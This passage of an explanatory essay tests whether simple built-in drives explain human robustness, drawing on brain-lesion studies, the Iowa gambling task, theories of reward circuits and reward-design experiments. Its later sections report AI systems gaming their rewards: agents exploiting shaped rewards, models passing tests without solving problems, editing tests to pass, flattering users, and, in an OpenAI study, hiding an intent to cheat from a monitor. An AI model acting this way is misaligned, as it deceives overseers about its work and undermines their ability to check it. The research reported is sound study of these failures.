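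In a LessWrong commentary, Zvi Mowshowitz disputes Sutskever's view of human robustness. He calls the record of human emotions a very mixed bag, since they have adapted well in some ways and obviously fail people in others. But he also credits boredom and the fading of repeated pleasures with pushing people to try different things. Sutskever similarly said that emotions make people tire of one reward and pursue another.

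The evidence about food and drugs seems to favor Mowshowitz's view over Sutskever's, because a drive that misleads a large share of adults is more than a minor exception. Sutskever's claim is more plausible for the whole set of drives than for each one alone, since most people with an unreliable appetite still look after their children, keep their friends and notice when they are in pain. That robustness may come from many drives limiting one another rather than from each drive being simple.

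### Survivors, learners and cooks

Field observations miss simple rules that led to extinction, because biologists can only observe the behavior of species that have survived. Publication creates the opposite bias by favoring striking failures. A beetle trying to mate with a beer bottle is more likely to be reported in a journal than a beetle ignoring one. A fair test would classify many species' rules by complexity before their environment changed and then count which ones failed.

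An animal's rule can also seem simple because research on it is incomplete. Hutchinson and Gigerenzer report that a researcher responsible for some of the nicest examples of simple rules in social insects suspected that further work would replace many of them with more complex ones. They also cite an experiment in which real hummingbirds did better than every simple movement rule simulated, in two of three artificial environments.

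Even a rule that works well today may not have evolved for its current use. Hutchinson and Gigerenzer compare careless claims that a rule did so to the old idea that flamingos are pink to hide against the sunset. They add that people refine their heuristics through experience and culture, which makes it hard to attribute their good fit to natural selection.

Cultural practices can protect people from dietary problems that their appetites don't detect. Maize contains the vitamin niacin, but in a form that people absorb poorly, and nobody can taste the problem. Cooks in Mesoamerica soaked the grain in limewater, which releases the niacin. Europeans had the same appetites, but maize spread to Europe without this practice, and many poor people who lived on it developed pellagra, a disease that can be fatal.

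## Evidence from the brain: patients without normal emotion, and the number of built-in drives

Behavior alone rarely shows how many drives a person has or what each contributes to a decision. Brain damage provides a different kind of evidence, because it sometimes disrupts emotion while leaving most other abilities intact.

Sutskever began his argument by telling Patel about a patient without emotions who was still articulate and did fine on tests, but took hours to choose his socks and made very bad financial decisions. Sutskever didn't name the patient, but the closest published case is probably EVR, whom Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described in 1985. A McGill University website about the brain identifies EVR as the "Elliot" of Damasio's later writing.

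### An accountant who couldn't choose a restaurant

Loring and Meador (2006), in *Case studies of focal prefrontal lesions in Man*, retell the case of EVR, a successful accountant. He was 35 when doctors found a large tumor pressing on both frontal lobes. Surgeons removed it, and he lost tissue on both sides of the brain in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which lies just above the eyes and along the lower inner surface of the frontal lobes.

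Two years later, EVR had a verbal IQ of 120 and a memory score of 140, where 100 is average. He could discuss the economy and gave sensible answers to moral problems. But he had put his savings into a business with a man his former employer had fired, and lost everything. New employers fired EVR for being late and disorganized. His wife left him, and a second marriage also failed. He kept dead houseplants and five broken television sets.

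EVR took a very long time to make small choices. *Economic and social values in the brain* (Messimeris, Levy and Le Bouc, 2023) quotes the 1985 report on how he tried to choose a restaurant. He compared seating plans, menus and management, drove to each place to see how busy it was, and still couldn't decide.

Discover's *Thinking Faster* retells a similar story from Damasio's book *Descartes' Error*. Damasio offered a patient two dates for his next appointment, and the patient spent almost half an hour listing reasons for and against each. When Damasio finally picked one, the patient said that was fine. The patient's weak emotional reactions may have helped him on a recent drive. According to the book, he had calmly crossed a patch of ice where another driver had panicked, braked and skidded off the road.

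### How a feeling could work as a forecast

Damasio (1996), in *The somatic marker hypothesis and the possible functions of the prefrontal cortex*, proposed an explanation. "Somatic" means "of the body". Suppose a man once lost money to a charming but unreliable partner, and someone similar now offers him a deal. In Damasio's account, three things happen:

1. The man recalls facts about such deals and imagines how this one might turn out.
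2. His ventromedial cortex, which has stored a link between this kind of situation and the earlier distress, triggers part of that distress again. His body may actually change, or his brain may only simulate the change.
3. The unpleasant state marks the deal as bad, so he can reject it without working through every possibility. This can happen without his noticing.

Damasio argues that without these markers, all the options seem about equally good, and the person has to reason through each one. That would explain EVR's trouble choosing restaurants. He had plenty of information but seemed to lack a stopping rule like those in satisficing and take-the-best.

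A marker resembles a value function because it evaluates an option before the outcome occurs. But in Damasio's hypothesis, people learn from experience to link a business deal with distress, while they inherit the capacity for distress and the ability to form such links. So even if the hypothesis is right, losing the markers doesn't show that a simple, inherited value function had guided the patient.

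### Four decks of cards

EVR did well on standard tests, so Damasio's group needed one that he would fail. Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (1994), in *Insensitivity to future consequences following damage to human prefrontal cortex*, introduced what psychologists now call the Iowa gambling task. A player gets $2,000 in play money and turns over 100 cards, one at a time, from any of four decks. Every card pays something, but some also carry a penalty:

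| Deck | Gain per card | Penalties in ten cards | Result after ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | Five, totaling $1,250 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | One of $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | Five, totaling $250 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | One of $250 | +$250 |

Players don't know any of this at the start, or how long the game will last. Someone who took all 100 cards from decks A and B would lose $2,500, and someone who took them all from C and D would gain $2,500. The decks with the larger immediate rewards have the lower long-term value, so the game tests whether a player can learn to estimate value.

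The researchers tested EVR, six patients with similar damage, 44 healthy people and nine people with damage elsewhere in the brain. Healthy players tried all the decks and at first often returned to A and B, but by about halfway through they had settled on C and D. The nine people with damage elsewhere did about as well. EVR and the six similar patients drew more cards from the bad decks than from the good ones. Damasio writes that they lost the whole loan and had to borrow more. EVR took the test three more times over the following months and didn't improve, whereas healthy players did.

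Losing did affect the patients. After a big penalty, they avoided that deck for a while, as healthy players did, but they soon went back to it. In another version of the task, the penalties came immediately and the larger rewards came later. The immediate penalties influenced the patients more than the later rewards did, so an unusually strong attraction to rewards can't explain their choices.

Bechara and coworkers then measured tiny changes in players' sweating (*Failure to Respond Autonomically to Anticipated Future Outcomes*, 1996). After some experience with the game, healthy players began to sweat slightly in the few seconds before they took a card from a bad deck. The seven patients didn't, although they reacted normally when they lost money. Their response to reward and punishment seemed intact, but they did not forecast either one. This is the best evidence that some emotional reactions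 act as value estimates.

However, Bechara and colleagues had selected patients who already made bad decisions in daily life, so their results can't show how often damage to this region causes such decisions.

### What else could explain the results

Players in Damasio's laboratory began to sweat before they could say anything useful about the decks. This was partly why he thought it less plausible that healthy players first work out which decks are bad and sweat because they know it.

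Tiago Maia and James McClelland challenged that evidence in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis* (2004). The Iowa researchers had asked players broad questions about what was going on in the game. Maia and McClelland asked healthy players for details, such as how much they expected to win or lose with each deck. Players who chose well could nearly always report enough knowledge to justify their choices, so an unconscious bodily signal wasn't necessary to explain them. The signals may still matter, because some patients in an earlier Iowa study could say which decks were bad but kept choosing them.

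The sweating is ambiguous. The bad decks have larger wins and larger penalties than the good ones, so players might sweat because more money is at stake. In 2002, Ian Tomb and colleagues changed the decks so that the good ones had the larger wins and penalties. Players then sweated more before choosing from the good decks, but still preferred them.

Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah questioned what the task measures. In the original version, deck B pays $100 eight times before its first penalty. Players have good reason to like it at first and must then change their minds, which psychologists call reversal learning. In 2005, Fellows and Farah rearranged the cards so that the bad decks had early penalties. Patients with ventromedial damage did about as well as healthy people on this version. Patients with damage to the upper outer part of the frontal lobes still did badly, so poor performance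 on this task isn't specific to one kind of damage.

Messimeris and colleagues found fairly consistent evidence that ventromedial damage impairs reversal learning. They also describe an experiment in which people ate a food until they were full and then chose between cues for different foods. Patients with this damage kept choosing the cue for the food they had just eaten. If this is the main deficit, the damaged region mostly helps people update learned values, which matters for robustness to change. A fixed, simple set of emotions can't update values on its own.

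### Damage to thinking as well as feeling

The ideal patient for Sutskever's argument would have no emotion and an otherwise intact mind. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* questions whether the patient he cites lost all emotion and whether the damage spared the parts of the brain needed for thinking.

*Human lesion studies of ventromedial prefrontal cortex* (Schneider and Koenigs, 2017) reviews studies in which patients with damage to this region had trouble imagining future or fictional events. In one study, patients asked to search for an apartment took longer than healthy people and found fewer workable options. This difficulty could explain bad decisions even if the patients' emotions were intact, since a person who can't picture next year will have trouble planning for it.

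Patients with this damage still have emotions. Many are irritable and easily frustrated. Some studies found that patients responded weakly to disturbing pictures. But another found that they felt normal emotions when researchers tried to change their mood, and that they generally had more negative feelings than other people. The region has no sharp borders, and tumors and strokes destroy different parts of it in different people, which may explain some of the disagreement.

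According to Messimeris and colleagues, most of these patients still make simple choices readily, though slightly less consistently. For example, a patient might choose tea over coffee one day and coffee the next. Other brain regions seem able to do much of the processing these choices require.

The damage sometimes improves decisions. *Reduced decision bias and more rational decision making* (2021) compared 33 healthy people with 16 patients who had damage on one side of the medial frontal cortex and one rare patient with damage on both sides. Participants chose between options and bet on the results. Previous bets biased the patients less than they biased the healthy people.

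Emotional signals may teach a child what matters, as a reward function does, as well as guiding decisions later. Two patients injured in infancy fit this idea, though two cases are very little evidence. Loring and Meador describe a woman injured by a car at 15 months and a man who had a tumor removed at three months. As adults they stole, neglected their children and couldn't keep a job. EVR could still explain how people ought to behave because he had learned it before his surgery, but these two couldn't, presumably because they had never learned it.

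### A short list of drives or a long one?

If evolved signals train the rest of the brain, their number matters. Sutskever thinks emotions might be simple enough to map out completely. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* objects that emotions are incredibly complex, and that most people would struggle to distinguish awe from wonder or jealousy from envy. But people could learn these distinctions by building on a few inherited reactions, so the number of emotions they can name is weak evidence of how many evolution supplied.

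Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind researcher who runs the nonprofit Convergent Research, made a more specific case for complexity in December 2025. In *AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, he talked to Patel about loss functions, the formulas that score a network's errors during training. AI researchers usually prefer simple ones, such as how well a model predicts the next word. Marblestone suspects that evolution produced many different loss functions for different brain areas, and that they switch on at different ages. On this view, much of what evolution built into the brain is in these training signals, while the learning method may be fairly general.

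In an essay for the magazine Asterisk, Marblestone draws on Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, who divides the brain into two systems. The *learning subsystem*, which includes the cortex, starts out knowing little and builds a model of the world. The *steering subsystem*, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is mostly fixed at birth and produces reflexes and the signals that train the learning subsystem. Squirrels and people have broadly similar learning subsystems, but a young squirrel's steering subsystem draws its attention to acorns, while a human baby's draws its attention to faces and voices.

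Byrnes guesses that the brain's reward circuits are equivalent to tens of thousands of lines of pseudocode, an informal version of a computer program. That is far more complex than the reward functions in the simulations described earlier, most of which had fewer than ten adjustable numbers, though still far simpler than a model with billions of parameters. Byrnes places himself between Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and the brain and thinks the reward circuits are much simpler, and the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller, who thinks they are more complex.

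The genome has enough raw capacity for 30,000 lines specifying built-in drives. At 40 bytes a line, they would take up 1.2 megabytes, while the whole genome, at about 3 billion letters, fits in 750 megabytes. The noisiness of natural selection is probably a stricter limit, though selection had hundreds of millions of years to work on the oldest lines.

### Counting kinds of cells

Brain atlases provide some physical evidence about the number of built-in drives. Researchers make these atlases by measuring which genes are active in millions of single cells and grouping cells with similar patterns into types. Marblestone cites a 2023 atlas of the mouse brain by Fei Chen and colleagues, which sorted cells into about 5,000 groups. A disproportionate number of those groups were in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. The cortex is much larger but repeats a more limited set of types.

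In the same year, Kimberly Siletti and colleagues published an atlas of the human brain based on more than 3 million cell nuclei from three donors. They found 461 groups of cells, which they divided into 3,313 smaller groups. The neurons of the midbrain and hindbrain were again very diverse.

We would expect this pattern if evolution wrote many specific instructions into the steering system and left the cortex to learn. But a cell type isn't a drive. The hypothalamus and brainstem also control body temperature, hormones, breathing and heartbeat, and these functions may need special cells without adding anything to the reward function. A drive may also use several cell types or share one with other drives. The count also depends on how finely researchers divide the cells, as the two human totals show. So although the atlases are good evidence that the older parts of the brain are complicated,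 they are only weak evidence that the reward signals from those parts are complicated.

Studies of particular circuits give more direct evidence. The fruit fly has about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different compartments of its learning center, so even a fly seems to learn from more than one signal. In mice, Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard found neurons in the hypothalamus that make isolation unpleasant and lead the animal to seek company. These examples count against a single, all-purpose reward, but they don't show whether people have 20 built-in signals or 2,000.

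### How a flinch could come to cover a word

A long list of drives would still leave Sutskever's puzzle about social desires. The genome can't contain a detector for "my colleagues respect me", because it can't know in advance which neurons will represent colleagues. Byrnes has a proposal for this, which Marblestone explained to Patel with a spider:

1. An inborn visual system, separate from the cortex, detects something small, dark and fast moving toward the body.
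2. The steering system makes the person flinch and sends a negative reward.
3. Another group of neurons, perhaps in the amygdala, learns to predict the flinch a moment before it happens. Its inputs come from the learning system, which has by now formed a concept of spiders.
4. Hearing "there's a spider on your back" activates the same concept. The predictor responds, and the steering system can react with alarm even though the eyes have detected nothing.

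Byrnes calls these predictors "thought assessors". Suppose a child's spider neurons are active on ten occasions and the child flinches after eight of them, but flinches on only one in 100 other occasions. The spider neurons then predict flinches well, so their connection to the predictor grows stronger. If the child flinches as often in the kitchen as elsewhere, the kitchen neurons don't help predict flinches and lose their influence. Because the predictor learns which neurons are useful, the genome doesn't have to specify where the spider neurons are.

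The predictor has to affect the reward itself. In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes compares seeing a big spider with knowing that one is nearby but out of sight. If only the sight of it triggered a negative reward, a person could feel better by closing their eyes, and would gradually learn not to worry about hidden spiders. If the predictor can also trigger the negative reward, hidden spiders stay unpleasant.

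One difficulty is that talk about spiders is rarely followed by an actual spider, so the predictor should eventually learn to ignore the word. Byrnes answers in his series *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* that when the steering system has no information of its own, it often accepts the predictor's output. The prediction then counts as correct, so the predictor has no error to learn from. This might help explain why some fears last for years without new bad experiences. But people with phobias often improve after repeated safe contact with what they fear, so the brain must also have some way to correct the predictor.

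The same process could produce social desires. The steering system might have crude detectors for faces or friendly voices, and a predictor would learn which concepts go with them. A person could then feel shame in front of an admired scientist without an inborn concept of science. Sutskever's own guess, which relied on fixed locations in the cortex, fails because the regions move when a child loses half the brain. This proposal avoids that problem because a predictor can learn from the relevant neurons wherever they end up.

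It also suggests how evolution could add social drives quickly, which Sutskever found mysterious. If the learner and the machinery for building predictors already exist, a new drive may need only a rough detector and a reaction. Each drive could be simple and still apply to things our ancestors never encountered, because the learner supplies the modern concepts. This would support part of Sutskever's claim, though Byrnes thinks there may be hundreds or thousands of predictors.

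### Which steps have experimental support

The first two steps have the strongest support. In 2013, Melis Yilmaz and Markus Meister found that untrained mice fled or froze when a dark disk expanded overhead, like a diving bird. Later experiments linked this response to the superior colliculus, the inborn visual system in Marblestone's account. In 2017, Stefanie Hoehl and colleagues found that six-month-old babies' pupils widened more at pictures of spiders than of flowers. That suggests an inborn sensitivity to spiders, but wider pupils aren't necessarily a sign of fear.

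There is also good evidence that the amygdala learns to predict unpleasant events. A rat that repeatedly hears a tone before a shock soon freezes at the tone, and damage to the amygdala largely prevents this. Words can have a similar effect on people. In 2001, Elizabeth Phelps and colleagues told volunteers that they might get a shock when they saw a certain color. They never got one, but the color made them sweat and activated the left amygdala. This fits the fourth step, although other theories of fear also predict that people will react to a warning.

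A computer model shows that a learner can get a more abstract concept from a crude inborn signal. Shimon Ullman, Daniel Harari and Nimrod Dorfman (2012) gave a program a simple detector that registers when one thing makes another move. The program treated whatever caused the movement as a likely hand, and so learned to recognize hands in videos. It then learned to judge where people were looking by assuming that people tend to look at their hands when they pick something up. The model shows that this method can work, but not that babies use it.

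The least certain part is whether learned predictors feed back into the reward signal, as Byrnes's theory requires. Songbirds provide the best indirect evidence in Marblestone's essay. A young bird memorizes an older bird's song and practices it thousands of times, and its dopamine neurons respond according to how close each note comes to the remembered one. When the bird sings to a possible mate, these error signals are suppressed. The reward therefore depends on a learned memory and on the social situation, so an inborn sound detector couldn't produce it. But this doesn't show that the bird's brain built the signal the way Byrnes proposes.

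Marblestone calls the theory very speculative and says nobody has fully worked out its biological details. For a strong test, researchers would need to find a predictor for one inborn reaction, switch it off, and check whether the animal still reacts to the original danger but no longer to learned signs of it. To count these predictors, they would also need to trace the connections between the two systems. They have a complete wiring map of the fruit fly's brain, but they can't learn from flies how people come to care what colleagues think of them.

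## Training experiments: simple and elaborate reward functions

Engineers write or train an artificial agent's reward function, whereas nobody has a complete list of the rewards built into a human brain. Engineers can therefore give the same learner different rewards and compare the results.

A designer can reward only the final result or add smaller rewards along the way. Suppose an agent has to ride a simulated bicycle to a target. A reward of 1 for arriving and 0 otherwise is simple and matches what the designer wants, but an untrained agent that keeps falling over may never arrive, so it gets no signal to learn from. Reward shaping adds much more frequent rewards for heading toward the target, but the agent can collect these without doing the task.

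In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded their agent for riding toward the target but didn't punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 meters around its starting point, because it earned points while approaching the target and lost none while moving away.

This is a classic case of reward hacking, in which an agent scores well in ways the designer didn't intend. DeepMind (2020) calls it specification gaming and attributes it to a badly specified task rather than a flaw in the learning algorithm. The bicycle agent exploited its reward function even though the function had few terms. *Path Following and Stabilisation of a Bicycle Model* (2024) reports that later algorithms can steer a bicycle to its target without shaping, so the earlier need for shaping came partly from the learning algorithm.

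### A bonus that cancels around a loop

Suppose the bicycle can go around a loop of three places, A, B and C, and can leave for the target only from C. Every move around the loop costs 1 point, and reaching the target earns 100. The designer could add 3 points for each move in the right direction, or use a bonus that also charges the agent for going back:

| Move | Original reward | Simple bonus | Bonus that cancels |
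|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | −1 | +3 | +3 |
| B to C | −1 | +3 | +3 |
| C to A | −1 | 0 | −6 |
| Whole loop | −3 | +6 | 0 |

With the simple bonus, the agent gains a net 3 points per lap. If it has unlimited time and weights all future points equally, it should keep circling and never go to the target. With the other bonus, it still loses 3 points per lap, as it did originally.

To build a bonus that cancels, the designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds this to the reward for moving from s to the next state s′:

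γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here the potentials of A, B and C are 0, 3 and 6, and the discount factor γ is 1. The bonuses around the loop sum to (3 − 0) + (6 − 3) + (0 − 6) = 0. Each potential is added once and subtracted once, so the sum is zero whatever the potentials are.

In *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999), Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved that adding such a bonus never changes which behavior is best. Even when later rewards are discounted, the positive part of each bonus cancels the negative part of the next, leaving only the discounted potential of the final state minus the potential of the starting state. The designer sets the final state's potential to zero, and in a task that never ends, discounting shrinks that term to zero. The bonuses therefore add up to −Φ(start) whatever the agent does, and adding the same number to every option's total doesn't change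 their order.

They also proved that any other kind of bonus can make the agent's best behavior worse for the original task, unless the designer knows more about the environment. (Multiplying the whole reward by a positive number is harmless too.)

The theorem holds however many terms Φ has, so even a very long potential would leave the best behavior unchanged. In the bicycle experiment, one badly chosen term was enough to make the bicycle go in circles. So at least for this kind of addition, the number of terms is a poor guide to the risk.

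A natural choice for Φ is a rough estimate of the reward to expect from each state. Klassen (2016), in slides also titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describes a test in which an agent had to cross a grid. Each move went in the intended direction 80% of the time and in a random direction otherwise. The distance to the goal divided by 0.8 gave a rough estimate of the number of moves left, and the potential was minus that number. Ng and his coauthors report that such potentials can greatly reduce learning time.

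Wiewiora showed in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with this bonus makes the same updates as one that starts with Φ as its initial value estimates. The bonus therefore works like a prior that experience can correct. The simple bonus in the table changes the goal, so more experience doesn't help.

### Teaching a robot to run

The theorem is about the best possible behavior, which a real learner may never find. In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, Jeon, Heim and colleagues (2023) tested how well the theorem applies in practice by training a simulated humanoid robot to run. Their basic reward had eight terms, including ones for following speed commands, moving smoothly and not falling. They then added three terms for staying upright, keeping the body at a set height and holding the legs straight and symmetrical.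 In one version the robot earned these added rewards for being in the right posture, and in the other, which used potentials, it earned them for improving its posture.

With the basic reward alone, the robots tended to run with their legs turned inward and often fell in fast turns. Adding extra terms, either as potentials or as direct rewards, fixed both problems, so the longer rewards were better here. The potentials hardly sped up learning, but they made the reward much easier to tune. When the researchers varied the weight of each extra term from a tenth of its tuned value to ten times it, the robot still ran well with potentials. With large direct rewards for posture, it gave up running performance to collect them. A large reward for staying upright did the most harm, because a running body naturally leans and sways.

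The researchers broke one condition of the theorem by setting γ to 1 in the bonus but not in the learner, because training was unstable otherwise. The results therefore show that rewarding improvement is useful, but they aren't a strict test of the theorem.

### A reward tuned to one learner

Designers usually adjust a reward by trial and error until the agent does what they want. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) studied the risks of this in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, using the same hungry-thirsty world as the simulations of evolved rewards. In that world, a thirsty agent can't eat, and the true score is the number of steps without hunger.

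Researchers tested 5,196 reward functions of the same form, each defined by four numbers. When they changed only the learner's discount factor, from 0.99 to 0.8, the ranking of the reward functions changed almost completely, with a correlation of only 0.07 between the two rankings. One reward function led to a true score of roughly 5,000 to 20,000 at a discount factor of 0.99 and 87,000 to 102,000 at 0.8.

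All these rewards had the same number of terms, so extra terms can't explain the difference. A short reward can still overfit if a designer tunes its numbers to one learner.

In a smaller test of 107 expert-written rewards, the simple reward of 1 for each step without hunger was the best for two of the four learning algorithms. A different reward did better for the other two. This is still the clearest success for a simple reward in these studies, but the reward was also identical to the true score, so its accuracy may explain the result better than its simplicity.

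Booth and colleagues also gave 30 people with training in reinforcement learning an hour to design a reward for this world. Every available algorithm could learn from the plain reward, but 97% of the participants shaped theirs. When food and water were in neighboring corners, 83% of the submitted rewards had a best policy that did the task properly, compared with 47% when food and water were in opposite corners.

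One participant gave the agent 0.3 points for each step on which it was hungry but not thirsty, reasoning that avoiding thirst mattered more than avoiding hunger. The best policy was then to stand at the water and drink forever. On the smaller grid, food can be nine steps away, and the agent has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step, so it would reach food at that distance without getting thirsty only 39% of the time (0.9⁹). Staying at the water earned 0.3 points every step. The participant had ranked the situations by how good they seemed and overlooked that the agent accumulates points over many steps.

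### Cars that should have stayed parked

Driving is a harder case because the true goal has many parts. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) list eight things a reward for driving may have to cover, including progress, collisions, the law, fuel and the passengers' comfort. A very short reward would therefore be inaccurate. If it left out comfort, for example, it wouldn't discourage violent braking.

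A review of 19 papers on training self-driving cars found that at least 13 used shaping, such as rewards for staying near the center of the lane or penalties for changing lanes. A lane-change penalty could discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving erratically. All eight research groups that described how they designed their rewards had used trial and error.

In seven of the nine papers whose total rewards Knox and colleagues could calculate, driving halfway and then crashing earned more than staying parked. For the other two, they calculated the crash rate above which parking would earn more than driving. Even under the strictest reward function, driving earned more at a crash rate about 2,000 times their rough estimate for drunk 16- and 17-year-olds.

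A simple example shows how a sensible-looking reward can go this wrong. Suppose a car earns points for progress, up to 100 for a full trip, gets 0 for staying parked, and loses 100 if it crashes. A crash halfway leaves it with 50 − 100 = −50 points. Driving has a higher expected reward than parking as long as more than a third of trips succeed. To make parking better at any crash rate above 1 in 100,000 trips, the penalty would have to be about 10 million points.

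With a penalty that large, a beginner might learn never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the car improves. The papers were early research, and one of the nine rewards was for a racing game, so the comparison with human drivers isn't evidence about cars now on the road. But the comparison shows that choosing the right weights can matter more than the number of terms.

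### Over-optimizing a learned judge

No one can write a formula for a good answer to every question people ask a chatbot. Companies therefore ask people which of two answers is better and train a neural network, called a reward model, to predict their choices. They then train the chatbot to give answers that score well on the reward model.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when this training goes too far. Human judgments are expensive, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model, the "gold" model, in place of human judges. It compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of these comparisons to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model's answers against one of the small models and scored those answers with the gold model.

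At first both scores rose. After a while, the gold score peaked and began to fall, while the small model's score kept going up. The researchers measured how far the answers had shifted from the original ones by d, the square root of a standard distance between probability distributions. When they had the language model write many answers and kept the one that the small reward model scored highest, the gold score followed

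R = d(α − βd)

Here α measures the early gain, and β measures how quickly the small model becomes misleading. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the gold score peaks at 1 when d is 2, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 150 answers. Choosing from 60,000 answers raises d to about 3.2 and lowers the gold score to 0.66. If β is 0.15 instead, the gold score for 60,000 answers is 1.66. Training by reinforcement learning gave a similar rise and fall, with log d replacing the second d in the formula.

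The larger reward models had a lower β, so they withstood more optimization. The smallest reward models were the easiest to exploit, which counts against the idea that simpler is safer. Gao and colleagues suggest answer length as an example of how a reward model can be exploited. If longer answers are usually better in the training data, the model may learn that longer is always better, and optimization then produces very long answers.

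A follow-up, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), found a similar rise and fall in methods that train on human choices without a separate reward model. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length. Correcting for length didn't prevent over-optimization and may have made it worse.

The gold model stood in for human judges, and it belonged to the same family as the models it judged, which may have made large reward models look especially good. The language models were also small by today's standards. Gao and colleagues warned that their curves might no longer hold once models could deliberately manipulate the reward.

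The effect of the agent's own ability is less clear. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a language model five times as large didn't over-optimize more. But *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) reports cases in which, as agents became more capable, their behavior changed suddenly past some threshold and they did much worse on the true goal. A reward function that works with one agent may therefore fail with a more capable one.

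### Rules that a computer can check

Some answers don't need a learned judge. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese AI company DeepSeek described training a model called R1-Zero to reason with a reward of only two parts:

reward = accuracy + format

The accuracy part of the reward checks whether the final answer to a math problem is right or whether a program passes its tests. The format part checks whether the model formatted its answer as instructed. DeepSeek's researchers avoided neural reward models for reasoning tasks because they had seen reward hacking with such models in large-scale training. About a month earlier, in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), they had called rule-based checks resistant to manipulation.

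R1-Zero learned long chains of reasoning from this formula, but that is weaker evidence for simple rewards than it looks. The formula leaves out the correct answer to every math problem and the tests for every program, which someone had to supply. Counting those, the reward is far longer than two terms. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated), a survey, reports that the finished R1 also went through a stage with learned rewards for helpfulness and safety, which no short rule can check.

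The reward may also contribute less to the improvement than it seems. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), another survey, describes a finding by Rulin Shao and colleagues (2025) that random and even incorrect rewards can work like correct ones for some models. Random rewards raised one Qwen model's score on a math test by about 21 percentage points, compared with about 29 for correct rewards. Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so training probably brought out abilities the model already had. Models from other families gained little from random rewards.

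Tests of programs have proved easier to game than the answers to math problems. Tests cover a limited number of cases, so a program can pass them without doing what its user wanted. An agent that can edit the tests can also replace them with ones that always pass, an example Byrnes mentions in *Reward Function Design*.

In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI described a model that learned during training to make tests pass without solving the problems. A second model could often catch this by reading the first model's written reasoning. But when the researchers added a reward term that penalized reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat, and trained hard on it, the model kept cheating and learned to hide the intention, which made the cheating harder to detect.

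Ziqian Zhong, Aditi Raghunathan and Nicholas Carlini (2025) measured such cheating in *ImpossibleBench* by changing programming tests to contradict the instructions, so that a model could pass only by disobeying the instructions. In one version, OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the time. The tasks were deliberately strange, so the figure doesn't show how often models cheat in ordinary work. But it does show that a short, automatic check can be exploited even if it contains no neural network.

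### Rubrics and panels of judges

For tasks without a checkable answer, developers increasingly use rubrics, which are lists of specific criteria. For example, a rubric for a question about chest pain might give 5 points for advising urgent care, 3 for asking about medication and 2 for avoiding jargon. Another language model checks which criteria an answer meets, and the points for those criteria add up to the reward. A rubric has many more explicit parts than a single overall score, but each part may be easier to judge.

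There is some evidence that elaborate reward functions work. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025), Vijay Viswanathan and colleagues wrote a separate checklist for each instruction and compared this method with several others on the same starting model. Only the checklists improved performance on all five benchmarks, though the gains on the three they highlighted were a modest 3 to 6 points. They used small programs to check some criteria, such as whether an answer contained a required word, so the comparison wasn't purely between short and long rewards.

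Rubrics create their own kinds of reward hacking. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) reports that models learn to pad their answers to meet criteria for completeness. In *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (2025), Zenan Huang and colleagues found that their model had begun to flatter users and praise its own answers. They studied these behaviors and added a rubric to penalize them. Adding criteria can therefore close a loophole, but only after someone has noticed it.

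Much work in 2026 has addressed this problem. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies it, and *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes a remedy named after dropout, an old method of preventing overfitting by randomly switching off parts of a neural network during training. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tries another remedy on medical questions. In its setup, language models generate parts of the rubrics and also judge the answers. If the judge overlooks the same things as the rubric writer, extra criteria may add less protection than one would expect from their number.

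Combining several reward models has a similar limit. Thomas Coste and colleagues (2023) repeated Gao and colleagues' experiment with five reward models, and either based the reward on the lowest score or subtracted points when the models disagreed. An answer then needed high scores from all five, and over-optimization almost disappeared when the language model chose among many answers. But Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues found in *Helping or Herding?* (2023) that reward models often make the same mistakes, which a language model can still exploit. Like the two computers on the Ariane rocket, reward models protect against each other's failures only if they fail in different ways.

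### What protected the reward

A reward rarely seems to have worked well just because it had few terms. The reward for not being hungry worked well because it was the true goal, but a reward that short for driving would have left out most of what people care about. Short rewards may still help designers indirectly, because they are easier to check and have fewer weights to tune.

Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that reward models with the same error on unseen comparisons were equally robust, regardless of their size or how much data they were trained on. If so, larger reward models did better because they were more accurate. More data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, even the large reward models were hardly better than guessing.

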